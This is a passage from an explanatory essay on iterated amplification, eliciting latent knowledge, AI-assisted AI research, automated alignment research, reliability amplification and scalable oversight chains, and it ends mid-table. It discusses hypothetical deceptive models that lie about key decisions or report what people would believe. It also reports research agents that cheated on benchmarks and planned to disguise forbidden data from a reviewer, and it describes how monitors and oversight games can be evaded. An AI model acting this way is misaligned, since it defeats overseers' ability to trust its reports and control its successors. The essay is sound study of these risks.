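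Evan Hubinger has written about a similar plan called Microscope AI, which draws on the ideas of Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks. Developers train a network, examine what it has learned, and pass that knowledge on to people. They never use the network itself to make decisions. Barnes gives OpenAI's Microscope, a collection of images that show what individual neurons respond to, as an early example. The team that built it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart.

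Microscope AI extracts knowledge from a network after ordinary training, whereas imitative generalisation searches only among hypotheses that people can understand. Both work only if what the network knows can be put in a form that people understand. This may not be possible for some skills, such as the fluent translator's.

### The cost of the search and the danger in what it finds

Finding z may be much harder than training a network on D, because gradient descent can improve a network little by little, but a book is hard to improve through tiny changes to its words. Christiano suggested that people could propose notes or revisions while a model learned to imitate their proposals. The computer would then search through a compressed version of that model's possible outputs. He thought this could plausibly be easier than searching through all neural networks, and he was fairly optimistic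 about solving such engineering problems unless they proved impossible.

People are also bad at assigning probabilities to long lists of claims. A thousand claims may each seem reasonable and still be very unlikely to all be true, and some may contradict each other without anyone noticing. The search doesn't need an exact probability, since people can compare two versions of the notes and say which is more plausible. If amplified humans conclude that the network's implicit prior is better than their own, they can adopt it.

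A highly predictive z may also contain a harmful optimiser. The best notes for the hospital could include a program that forecasts well because it plans and reasons, and that program could have its own goals. It might forecast accurately for years and then lie about the one decision that matters to it. One commenter on Christiano's essay doubted that developers could use a prior that favours such agents to learn a safe prior. An agent with influence over the search would have a strong incentive to make the new prior look safe, even to people examining it with interpretability tools.

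Christiano's later work gives some reason to hope that a search favoring simple notes might find knowledge without finding an agent that uses it to pursue a goal. Such an agent must contain the knowledge along with everything else that makes it an agent, so the knowledge alone should be simpler. This approach works only if amplified humans can use the knowledge as effectively as the agent could.

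The final network can also be dangerous in rare cases. Daniel Kokotajlo asked about a model that trains on N human answers and then answers 10N questions. It could choose to give a catastrophic answer to any given question with probability 1/(10N). With N = 10,000, it would have about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in its 100,000 later answers. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only good average quality and that developers need some other protection against rare failures. Without that protection, they might not know which answers were bad.

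### Short hypotheses from language models

Several recent works have language models write hypotheses about data. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024), a model sees examples from two classes and writes hypotheses in plain English, each of which must be enough to classify a new example. This resembles a very small search for z, but the model uses its own prior, whereas Christiano wanted the prior to come from people.

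The survey *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025) defines hypothesis generation more strictly, as finding a statement from which all the observations follow logically. One mislabelled photo would refute a strict rule about huskies, but under Christiano's formula it would lower the score of the description of a wolf-like dog by only about 2 points.

Real data contains many such errors. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) cites an earlier result in which 12.5% more noise in the data reduced the accuracy of a language model's hypotheses from 71.2% to 50.9%. It proposes having several language models read raw text, such as reports of equipment failures, and choose a vocabulary for describing it. The vocabulary then guides the conversion of the text into formal facts, which a program can use to search for rules. In similar older systems, experts had to define the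 vocabulary. Either way, the search can find only rules that the vocabulary can express.

Repeating memorised hypotheses can also make a model look better at discovery than it is. If someone gives a language model medical records and it suggests that smoking causes lung cancer, the claim probably came from its training data. *Large Language Models* (2024), which examines the use of these models in economics, therefore requires that the test material not overlap with the model's training data.

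These experiments test only part of the scheme, because they use short hypotheses and language models do much of the judging that Christiano assigned to people. A full test would have people supply the prior and the predictions, and compare the result with a network trained on the same data. Neither Christiano nor Barnes reported such a test when describing the idea, which Barnes called "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

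### A diamond on camera

Even if the search worked, people might be unable to use what it found. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), develops this objection. It focuses on problems that would remain even if amplification and debate worked as hoped.

They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI chooses actions for which the predicted video looks good to people. It might lock a door to stop a thief, but it might also hang a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor must somehow take the picture into account to predict the video correctly in the second case. The developers would like to add a reporter, a model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond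 is still there.

People can train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to know the answer, but at least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator reports the information the predictor has. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers match on every case that people understand but differ when a trick is good enough to fool people. If the training data contains human mistakes, the human simulator even does slightly better in training, because it reproduces them.

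ARC proposes ways of training the reporter and then looks for any conceivable situation in which each one fails. It rejects a proposal if it finds even one such situation, however unlikely, because it wants a training method that works no matter how the AI thinks.

A person could operate the vault, for example, and try to fool the people watching. If the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a human could think of, the operator might exploit one while the observers check a few others and find nothing wrong. The operator knows what really happened and can train the reporter on it. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer then gives wrong answers, but one that simulates an observer who checks all 100 weaknesses gives correct ones. That second reporter will still miss an attack that uses physics no human understands.

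### Gradient descent against science

People could try to learn the missing physics with the help of AI assistants trained by amplification or debate. ARC's counterexample is that gradient descent may be more efficient than science. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, may take much less compute to train than a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. If a safe AI can use only slightly more compute than an unsafe one, its overseers may run out of compute before they understand everything the predictor has learned.

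Christiano, Cotra and Xu accept that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. Their own answer is imitative generalisation, which would let people adopt the best beliefs a similar search can find, without discovering them step by step.

But those beliefs may not mention diamonds. ARC calls this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things someone uses to describe the world. The report illustrates it with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change by three simple rules. Suppose the people in this world can see only how many cells are alive in each large block. They describe what they see as objects, one of which has five live cells and moves diagonally. The best possible predictor just applies the three rules to every cell. Someone who adopted it as z would predict observations very well but couldn't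 learn from z whether a familiar object had left a room.

In this example the translation is easy because each object is a fixed pattern of cells. A real network may work in ways that have no short description, so it may be unclear how to translate its internal state into "the diamond is gone". The meaning of "diamond" in the notes could also change without anyone noticing.

ARC replies that people could examine the predictor once they had it. If someone handed us the program that runs our universe, we might find ourselves in it within a few years, even if discovering its rules unaided would have taken tens of thousands. The right match between the program and ordinary life might seem obvious once we saw it. Because this isn't certain, ARC wanted a procedure for telling the right match from a convincing wrong one, and this is the problem it started with.

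### Making honesty the easier answer

If people can't label the hard cases, developers can try to make training favor the direct translator in some other way, such as by penalizing complexity. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several such penalties and found a way each could fail.

| Penalise a reporter if it … | Why this might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| is complicated | Translating a few concepts seems simpler than modelling a whole person | With a large enough predictor, the translation is more complicated than the person |
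| takes a lot of computation | It can reuse work that the predictor has already done | The training cases may be easy enough for a human simulator to handle cheaply |
| relies on the last stages of the prediction | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the video | The reporter may find out that people will be fooled before it finds out what happens |
| gives inconsistent answers across cases | A human simulator treats each case separately | A dishonest reporter can learn to pass the consistency checks |

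The third failure can occur if a robber tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. At that moment the predictor can't predict whether there will be a theft, but it can predict that no one will see one. A reporter trained to answer early can already answer that the diamond is safe, and people watching the video will agree.

The authors thought the penalties might still be useful together with imitative generalisation. Even a dishonest reporter might have to use direct translation as one of its tricks for answering quickly. People could then search for the tricks separately, in a form they can understand, and keep only the translation. They thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that the penalties could be improved enough for this to work.

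Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists. He and his coauthors couldn't say whether mismatched concepts made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty, because a predictor that plans or learns internally might be harder to question than one that only models the world.

Interpretability faces much the same problem. If one neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room, researchers can read the answer from it. But if the concept is spread across the network in a very complicated way, an interpretation may be more complicated than the network itself. Researchers could then find almost any structure they were looking for, and they would need a test to tell whether it was really in the network. ARC looks for a test that works for every possible network, whereas most interpretability researchers study existing networks and try to extend their methods as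 networks improve.

If Christiano, Cotra and Xu suddenly had to oversee a powerful AI, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat an action as suspect if any reporter flagged tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm where no human would is probably doing more than simulating a human. But if developers rewarded reporters for disagreeing with each other, an alarm would no longer mean much.

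## Using AI systems to research and train their successors

Training an honest reporter is an open research problem, and a developer could ask the agent to work on it. The agent could also look for faster ways to train networks, and it could write the software and run the experiments. This is the broadest amplification step, in which A[n] does research and A[n+1] is whatever that research produces.

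OpenAI advertised a modest example in July 2026, saying that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. (Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers shape how a model behaves.) *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution.

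### Narrow and broad IDA

Whether this still counts as IDA depends on the definition. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* proposed a narrow one, in which distillation uses only supervised learning and whatever is needed to make it safe. Broad IDA means creating increasingly strong safe AI systems with all available resources and tools. The commenter noted that this could include getting alignment researchers into a room with a whiteboard.

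The commenter expected narrow IDA to be slow. If a company needed X years to build a general AI without narrow IDA's restrictions, they gave a 5% chance that building an aligned one with narrow IDA would take at most 2X years, and a 30% chance that it would take at most 10X. They thought that training methods people can trust would probably produce much weaker systems than unrestricted methods would. Broad IDA allows any method as long as the result is safe, but it doesn't explain how to make it safe.

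Suppose A[3] discovers a new kind of network that learns twice as fast, and the developer uses it to build A[4]. A[4] contains no copies of A[3] and may never have seen any of its answers, so A[3]'s good intentions can affect A[4] only through the research. But an aligned agent can still be incompetent, and A[3] could try to build a trustworthy successor and fail. The inductive argument for IDA must therefore also assume that each agent is good enough at alignment research to align the next one.

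In return, this approach can make successors as capable as AI research allows. A research agent can use search, debate or any other amplification step where it helps, and it can invent new ones.

### Checking each successor

Nothing in this step preserves alignment, so safety depends on checking each successor. Suppose 10% of successors are misaligned, and a test catches 90% of those and passes every aligned one. A successor that passes has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. But a developer whose model fails will usually adjust it and test it again. Suppose the adjustments change the model's answers but not its aims, and a misaligned successor has an independent 10% chance of passing on each attempt. It then has a 65% chance of passing within ten attempts.

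The research needs monitoring too, since A[n] may be writing the code that trains and tests A[n+1]. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. That month it made more than a billion decisions and blocked over 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a person.

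Restricting one model doesn't necessarily slow the research much, either. In August, OpenAI required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers used more computing power for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

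### What the developers measured

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index's scale, taken from the research organisation Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, Claude "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

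Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at AL5 would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without anyone involved.

Anthropic did the rating itself, using its own models and internal records such as Slack messages. Those records may not show how much a person had to correct, and a model may overrate the work of similar models. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such figures.

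Surveying staff has problems too. For a risk report in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed employees about their use of its models. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and its own earlier research had found that people struggle to answer similar surveys accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

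OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim also rests on the company's own measurements. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human worked. That figure counts how long the agents ran, so it is weak evidence of how much they achieved.

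OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But the agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities.

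Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares such work with an employee's career. A new employee might fix a broken export button, a more experienced one might find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and a senior one decides what the team builds next quarter. OpenAI's intern can do the first kind of job, and work that Claude "leads" is often closer to the second. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

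### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could do a whole research project. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a neural network that works with tables receives data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work, acting as conference reviewers.

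They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the network, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agent did all the engineering without help. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nearly all of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. It was much worse at deciding what to do. For the personas project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It also finished both projects with more than half of its budget for model calls unspent.

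Whenever the agent asked another copy of the model to review a draft, the copy recommended rejection, often for the same reasons the human experts gave later. The agent responded by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use a reliable AI reviewer to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer could recognise a good one.

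The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample, although repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI can speed up its own development without making that development self-sustaining. Suppose the first successor takes six months to build. It makes research m times as fast, but the next advance takes k times as much work, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. If this repeats, then

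time for the next round = time for the last round × k/m

With m = 1.5 and k = 1.2, the rounds take 6 months, 4.8 months, 3.8 months and so on, and even an endless series would take no more than 30 months in total. With k = 1.8, they take 6 months, 7.2 months and 8.6 months, so progress slows even though each new agent is a faster researcher than the last.

The best evidence that the loop is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the assessment concludes that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. Including Anthropic's unreleased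 models strengthens the case. Mowshowitz accepts that one could argue from public models alone that the rate has hardly changed apart from a single jump.

Mowshowitz also reports that nothing METR observed would prevent further acceleration. He says a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human help, less than a year away.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including, according to Mowshowitz, its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if speed did double, that wouldn't show whether m is larger than k.

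Developers could also run into work that their agents can't do. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if the agents do the rest instantly. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It thinks computing power may also become a tighter limit. Its researchers ran more experiments than ever in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

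Whether agents can sustain progress in frontier AI depends on what kind of work produces it. Kirgis and colleagues cite several experiments in which agents beat human experts at tasks with a clear score, such as speeding up the training of small language models. Agents with poor research judgment could keep progress going if it comes mostly from thousands of such improvements, but its speed will still depend on people if it requires asking new questions or abandoning bad approaches. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development is of each kind.

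For now, AI appears to be speeding up its own development considerably, but people choose the problems and supervise the work. There is no public evidence that AI would keep improving itself without them.

### Ten alignment failures with a score

If capability research accelerates, alignment research may have to accelerate with it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models that already contribute to developing their successors could contribute as much to alignment research. It introduced an experiment, described by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

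In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went on to study ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks can measure.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
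| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
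| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes. It then saw the score, shared its findings with the others and tried again. The agents weren't allowed to have the small model imitate Claude or any other stronger model, and a method didn't count if it clearly damaged general abilities such as mathematics.

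The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a model's score from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero overall.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The models generally behaved better in tests with Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through long adversarial conversations.

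### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas. Each had published on at least one of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on a proposal. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents found something better for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the people never saw a score. The highest score from so many attempts is also partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above the average. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct contest. They propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine those methods. An agent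 cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

The agents may have outperformed human researchers by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic reports there that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap, while six researchers closed 20% on average. But it also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The agents didn't seem to need human ideas to get started. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's proposal did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks, so this shows little about whether the agents could have decided what to work on.

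In a further test, closer to IDA, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of Petri audit that produced this score, whereas the main experiment had kept Petri for the final test. The early version of Opus 4.8 had also already received some training related to alignment. The two models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the test shows little about aligning a much stronger successor.

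### Can alignment research keep up?

The case for using AI researchers is that the same AI progress that makes alignment urgent also provides more workers to research it. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. A developer who wants more alignment research could then assign more agents to it instead of training people for years.

But speeding up both kinds of research equally only preserves the balance between them. If each becomes twice as fast, the next successor arrives in half the time, after the same amount of alignment research, and people have half as long to evaluate that research. To gain a margin of safety, developers would have to give alignment a larger share. Raj reported that in one week of July 2026, safety work at Anthropic received about 6% of the computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power for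 research done by AI. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time but little computing power.

Automation may also help alignment research less than capability research. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train, but a failure that appears only after an agent has worked for several days takes much longer to study. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

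A more basic objection is that people may not recognise bad alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even honest agents that don't sabotage the work could produce research that looks compelling but contains errors that neither they nor people detect. This is worse than finding no solution, because the developers would wrongly believe that the next agent was safe. Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent debate, is one of the coauthors.

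Adding reviewers may not help if they are copies of one model. If ten reviewers each independently miss 20% of serious errors, all ten will miss the same error about once in ten million cases. Ten copies with the same blind spots could all miss the same 20%.

Chen and colleagues reply by choosing problems where they can judge a method by benchmarks fixed in advance rather than by someone's opinion of the research. This makes their results easier to trust, but the benchmarks miss failures that nobody has thought to measure or that are too rare to show up in a test. They suggest training a model to predict such failures from how earlier generations of models went wrong. An earlier version of their paper had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

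A misaligned AI researcher could do more harm than an incompetent one, because it could choose which failures to leave alone. It might fix every behaviour that the benchmarks test but leave its successor with an aim that they don't test. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Some agents planned to disguise forbidden training data so that the reviewer would approve it. The cheating never produced a winning method, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

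A developer can take precautions in case the AI doing the research is untrustworthy. Chen and colleagues kept the final benchmark where the agents couldn't reach it, made them describe each method before seeing the results, and used a monitor to compare the description with the code. But the agents and the monitor were both Opus 4.8, so they could share blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention its misbehaviour in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

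A developer could also use a weaker, better-understood model to do the alignment research, as with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. The weaker model would still need a way to tell whether its methods had worked on a successor that knew things it didn't. Chen and colleagues give eliciting a model's latent knowledge as an example of alignment work that is hard to supervise. If an agent claimed to have built an honest reporter, people would have to work out whether the reporter told them the truth or only what they would believe.

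## Whether iterated amplification keeps its value without an unlimited safe step

Nguyen wrote that IDA "would lose most if not all of its value" if its candidate steps failed and didn't lead researchers to better ones. The reasoning has three parts:

1. IDA's contribution is a concrete reason to expect a safe amplification step with no ceiling, or a very high one.
2. Only decomposition in the style of HCH supplies such a reason.
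3. A step that has a low ceiling or loses some alignment won't do.

### A plan or a way to divide the problem

Nguyen uses "IDA" to mean a research agenda, not the general method of alternating amplification and distillation. The agenda is supposed to identify procedures that would be safe, but without decomposition it would leave the amplification step unspecified.

Christiano thought more highly of the template, which he said he had introduced mostly as a tool for analysis. He liked it mainly because it divides the training of an aligned AI into two problems, finding a safe way to amplify and a safe way to distil. Both look easier than the whole, but he expected at least one of them to contain almost all of the difficulty.

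If he was right, the division doesn't make the problem much smaller, but it can still help researchers find the hard part. For example, when a distilled agent misbehaves, they can check whether the amplified system that trained it misbehaves the same way. If it does, they need a better amplification step. Otherwise, the fault is in distillation, and replacing decomposition may not help.

Christiano also thought developers would probably train AI in loops like this even if they never read his work. AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration appeared at about the same time as his proposal, and language models now learn from their own amplified answers. People therefore need to know when such loops stay aligned, even if nobody finds a step that can be safely repeated forever. Nguyen's first claim describes IDA fairly well as a plan for safe AI, but it leaves out IDA's use in understanding these loops.

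The claim that only decomposition offers a reason for optimism is harder to dismiss. Christiano's main candidates involved decomposition, and debate isn't much of a backup if he and Irving are right that debate and amplification will succeed or fail together. But HCH is a reason for hope, not a proof. By the end of 2021, Christiano was working at ARC on eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that could remain even if amplification and debate worked. ARC's change of direction suggests that even a successful version of decomposition might need help from another method, though it doesn't show that decomposition fails.

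### When a limited step would be enough

Nguyen describes a partial success in which IDA produces an AI that is better than people at one kind of work, such as proving theorems, but can't do much else. That AI could help people find a different design for safe AI. Christiano commented that aligned systems might fail to make full use of the available techniques, data and compute, and "still be good enough to help humans in important ways".

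A limited amplification step can be enough, but only if its ceiling is above the level an agent needs to design a safe successor by some other method. In the invented example from the beginning, an agent goes from level 10 to a ceiling of 21. If the design requires level 18, the agent reaches it after two rounds, and automated alignment research can replace further amplification. If it requires level 25, further rounds won't help.

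Even a modest reduction in risk could be worth a lot. Christiano told Filan in 2021 that the failure to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. On that estimate, a method that removed a tenth of the expected loss would save 1% or 2% of the future's value.

The help also has to come before competition pushes developers towards unsafe systems. Nguyen notes that social agreements could relieve this pressure, though probably only if the efficiency gap isn't too large.

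A more troubling possibility, which Wei Dai raised about HCH, is that the ceiling will be higher for dangerous work than for useful work. For example, designing a more destructive nuclear weapon may be easier to split up than getting countries to cooperate. An agent that was better at the first than the second could make a catastrophic war more likely while trying to do exactly what its users wanted.

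### How small failures add up

A step can also fall short by being slightly unreliable. An agent that fails on 1% of decisions will fail about 9.6% of the time on a task that needs ten correct decisions, and 63.4% of the time on one that needs 100.

The obvious remedy is to have three agents make each decision and go with the majority. If p is the chance that one agent fails and the failures are independent, the majority fails with probability

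3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 1%, that is about 0.03%. The table shows how much of this protection remains when the agents share some of their errors.

| Who makes each decision | Failure in one decision | In 10 decisions | In 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| Three agents with independent errors | 0.03% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Three agents, with half of each one's errors common to all | 0.5% | 5.0% | 39.9% |
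| Three agents that always fail together | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |

Voting can't correct an error that all the voters make, and copies of one model will often make errors that resemble the cases in the bottom two rows more than the case in the second.

Christiano called the general problem reliability amplification. The task is to use an agent that usually behaves well to build a system that fails much less often without being much less capable. In his 2016 proposal, three agents discuss a decision and each suggests an action. Each agent then votes for every suggestion it approves of, and the system picks at random among the suggestions with the most votes.

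Voting among agents is harder than repeating a calculation three times, because good agents may give different answers. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. If the good agents can't recognise one another's answers as good, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1%. Long projects are harder still. Three architects may each have a sound design for a house, but voting separately on every wall could produce a house that falls down. If they adopt one architect's design, the others can take over when that architect makes a mistake only if they understand the design well enough to continue it.

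The agents must also have similar abilities, because a misaligned agent much smarter than the other two could persuade them to accept a subtle failure. And the arguing takes time that all of them could have spent on the task.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give an example in which choosing among three attempts made an agent less safe. They let a program improve a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds. The best workflow wrote three solutions independently and selected one. With it, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the workflow looked harmless. The selection step tended to choose the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request is often the most dangerous. Telling the selection step to pay attention to safety raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

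### Does reliability keep up with capability?

In IDA, the failure rate after one round is the starting point for the next. Suppose each round combines ten decisions, protects each with a vote of three, and distils the result perfectly, including its failures. If errors are independent, an agent that fails 1% of the time is followed by agents that fail 0.3% and then 0.03% of the time. But an agent that starts at 5% is followed by agents that fail 7%, 13% and 39% of the time. The agents become more reliable with each round if the first fails less than about 3.5% of the time, and less reliable if it fails more often.

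Christiano made a similar argument in general terms. If voting reduces small failure rates more than proportionally, an agent that starts out reliable enough can gain both capability and reliability. But if good agents are only moderately good at recognising bad proposals, voting may only divide the failure rate by a fixed number, R, while costing Δ units of capability. If the amplification step adds Δ′ units and multiplies the failure rate by R′, then alternating the two methods brings a net gain only if

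Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

For example, suppose amplification adds 8 points and makes failures ten times as common, while each round of voting makes them four times rarer. Cancelling the extra failures takes about 1.7 rounds of voting. If each round subtracts 2 points, the agent still gains almost 5 overall, but if each subtracts 5, it ends up slightly worse than before.

Christiano thought the condition plausible but "definitely not a sure thing", and warned that cascading failures could otherwise be fatal to the plan. So a small loss of alignment in each round doesn't rule out a step if developers can correct the loss faster than it builds up. They can also do this with steps other than decomposition, since three agents that think for longer or look things up can still vote.

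### Inputs that fool every copy

Voting also doesn't help against an input that makes every copy fail. Security amplification is meant to make such inputs harder to find by showing each copy only a small piece of the input.

Christiano imagined an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, no agent needs to read the phrase. One agent receives only a message that there is a sentence made up of some list of words. A different helper holds each word and can answer questions about it, and the agents work out the meaning by passing messages. An attacker has to find an input that makes the agents produce the phrase themselves. The agents can make this less likely by choosing their words partly at random.

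The essay *universality and security amplification* describes how this protection could grow. Suppose the simplest message that can corrupt a single agent has a complexity of 50 on some scale. A group of agents that breaks every message at or above that level into simpler pieces is safe from that message, so an attack on the group must be more complex, perhaps 200. A group made of such groups might withstand anything below 800, and repeating the process could raise the threshold until any successful attack would be too complex to be feasible.

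For this to work, researchers need a way to break messages down and a way to measure their complexity. They must show that every message above some basic level of complexity splits into strictly simpler pieces, and that every message below that level is safe. They must also show that a group stays corrigible as long as its members do, which Yudkowsky doubts. Christiano later added that meta-execution can't work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible. Even if the approach worked, it would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human, not those that training introduced.

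Even partial protection of this kind would be an advantage over steps that show one agent the whole input, such as longer thought.

### A chain of overseers

Even a weak amplification step might be safe if developers increased capability by a small enough amount each time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes this hope for AI agents that do research. If each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, the old agent may be able to align the new one. Before deploying the new agent, the humans and AIs would estimate the probability that it isn't scheming against them.

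Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculated when such a chain helps. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger AI that tries to evade it. If E_G is the overseer's Elo rating in this game and E_H is the other AI's, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An AI that passes one check oversees the next. Every check must succeed for the chain to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of each check's chance of success.

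Using intermediate AIs to make each step smaller helps only if the rules favour the overseer. Suppose the final AI is 400 points above the first overseer, and the rules favour the overseer by 400 points when both players are equally capable. Checking the final AI directly works 50% of the time. With one intermediate AI, each check works 76% of the time and both work 58% of the time. With three, each check is more reliable, but all four work only 52% of the time. If the rules favour neither side, a direct check works 9% of the time, and adding one intermediate AI reduces this to 6%.

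Engels and colleagues estimated these advantages by having language models play four games. The table shows the best chain's chance of success when the final AI is 400 points above the first overseer in general capability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
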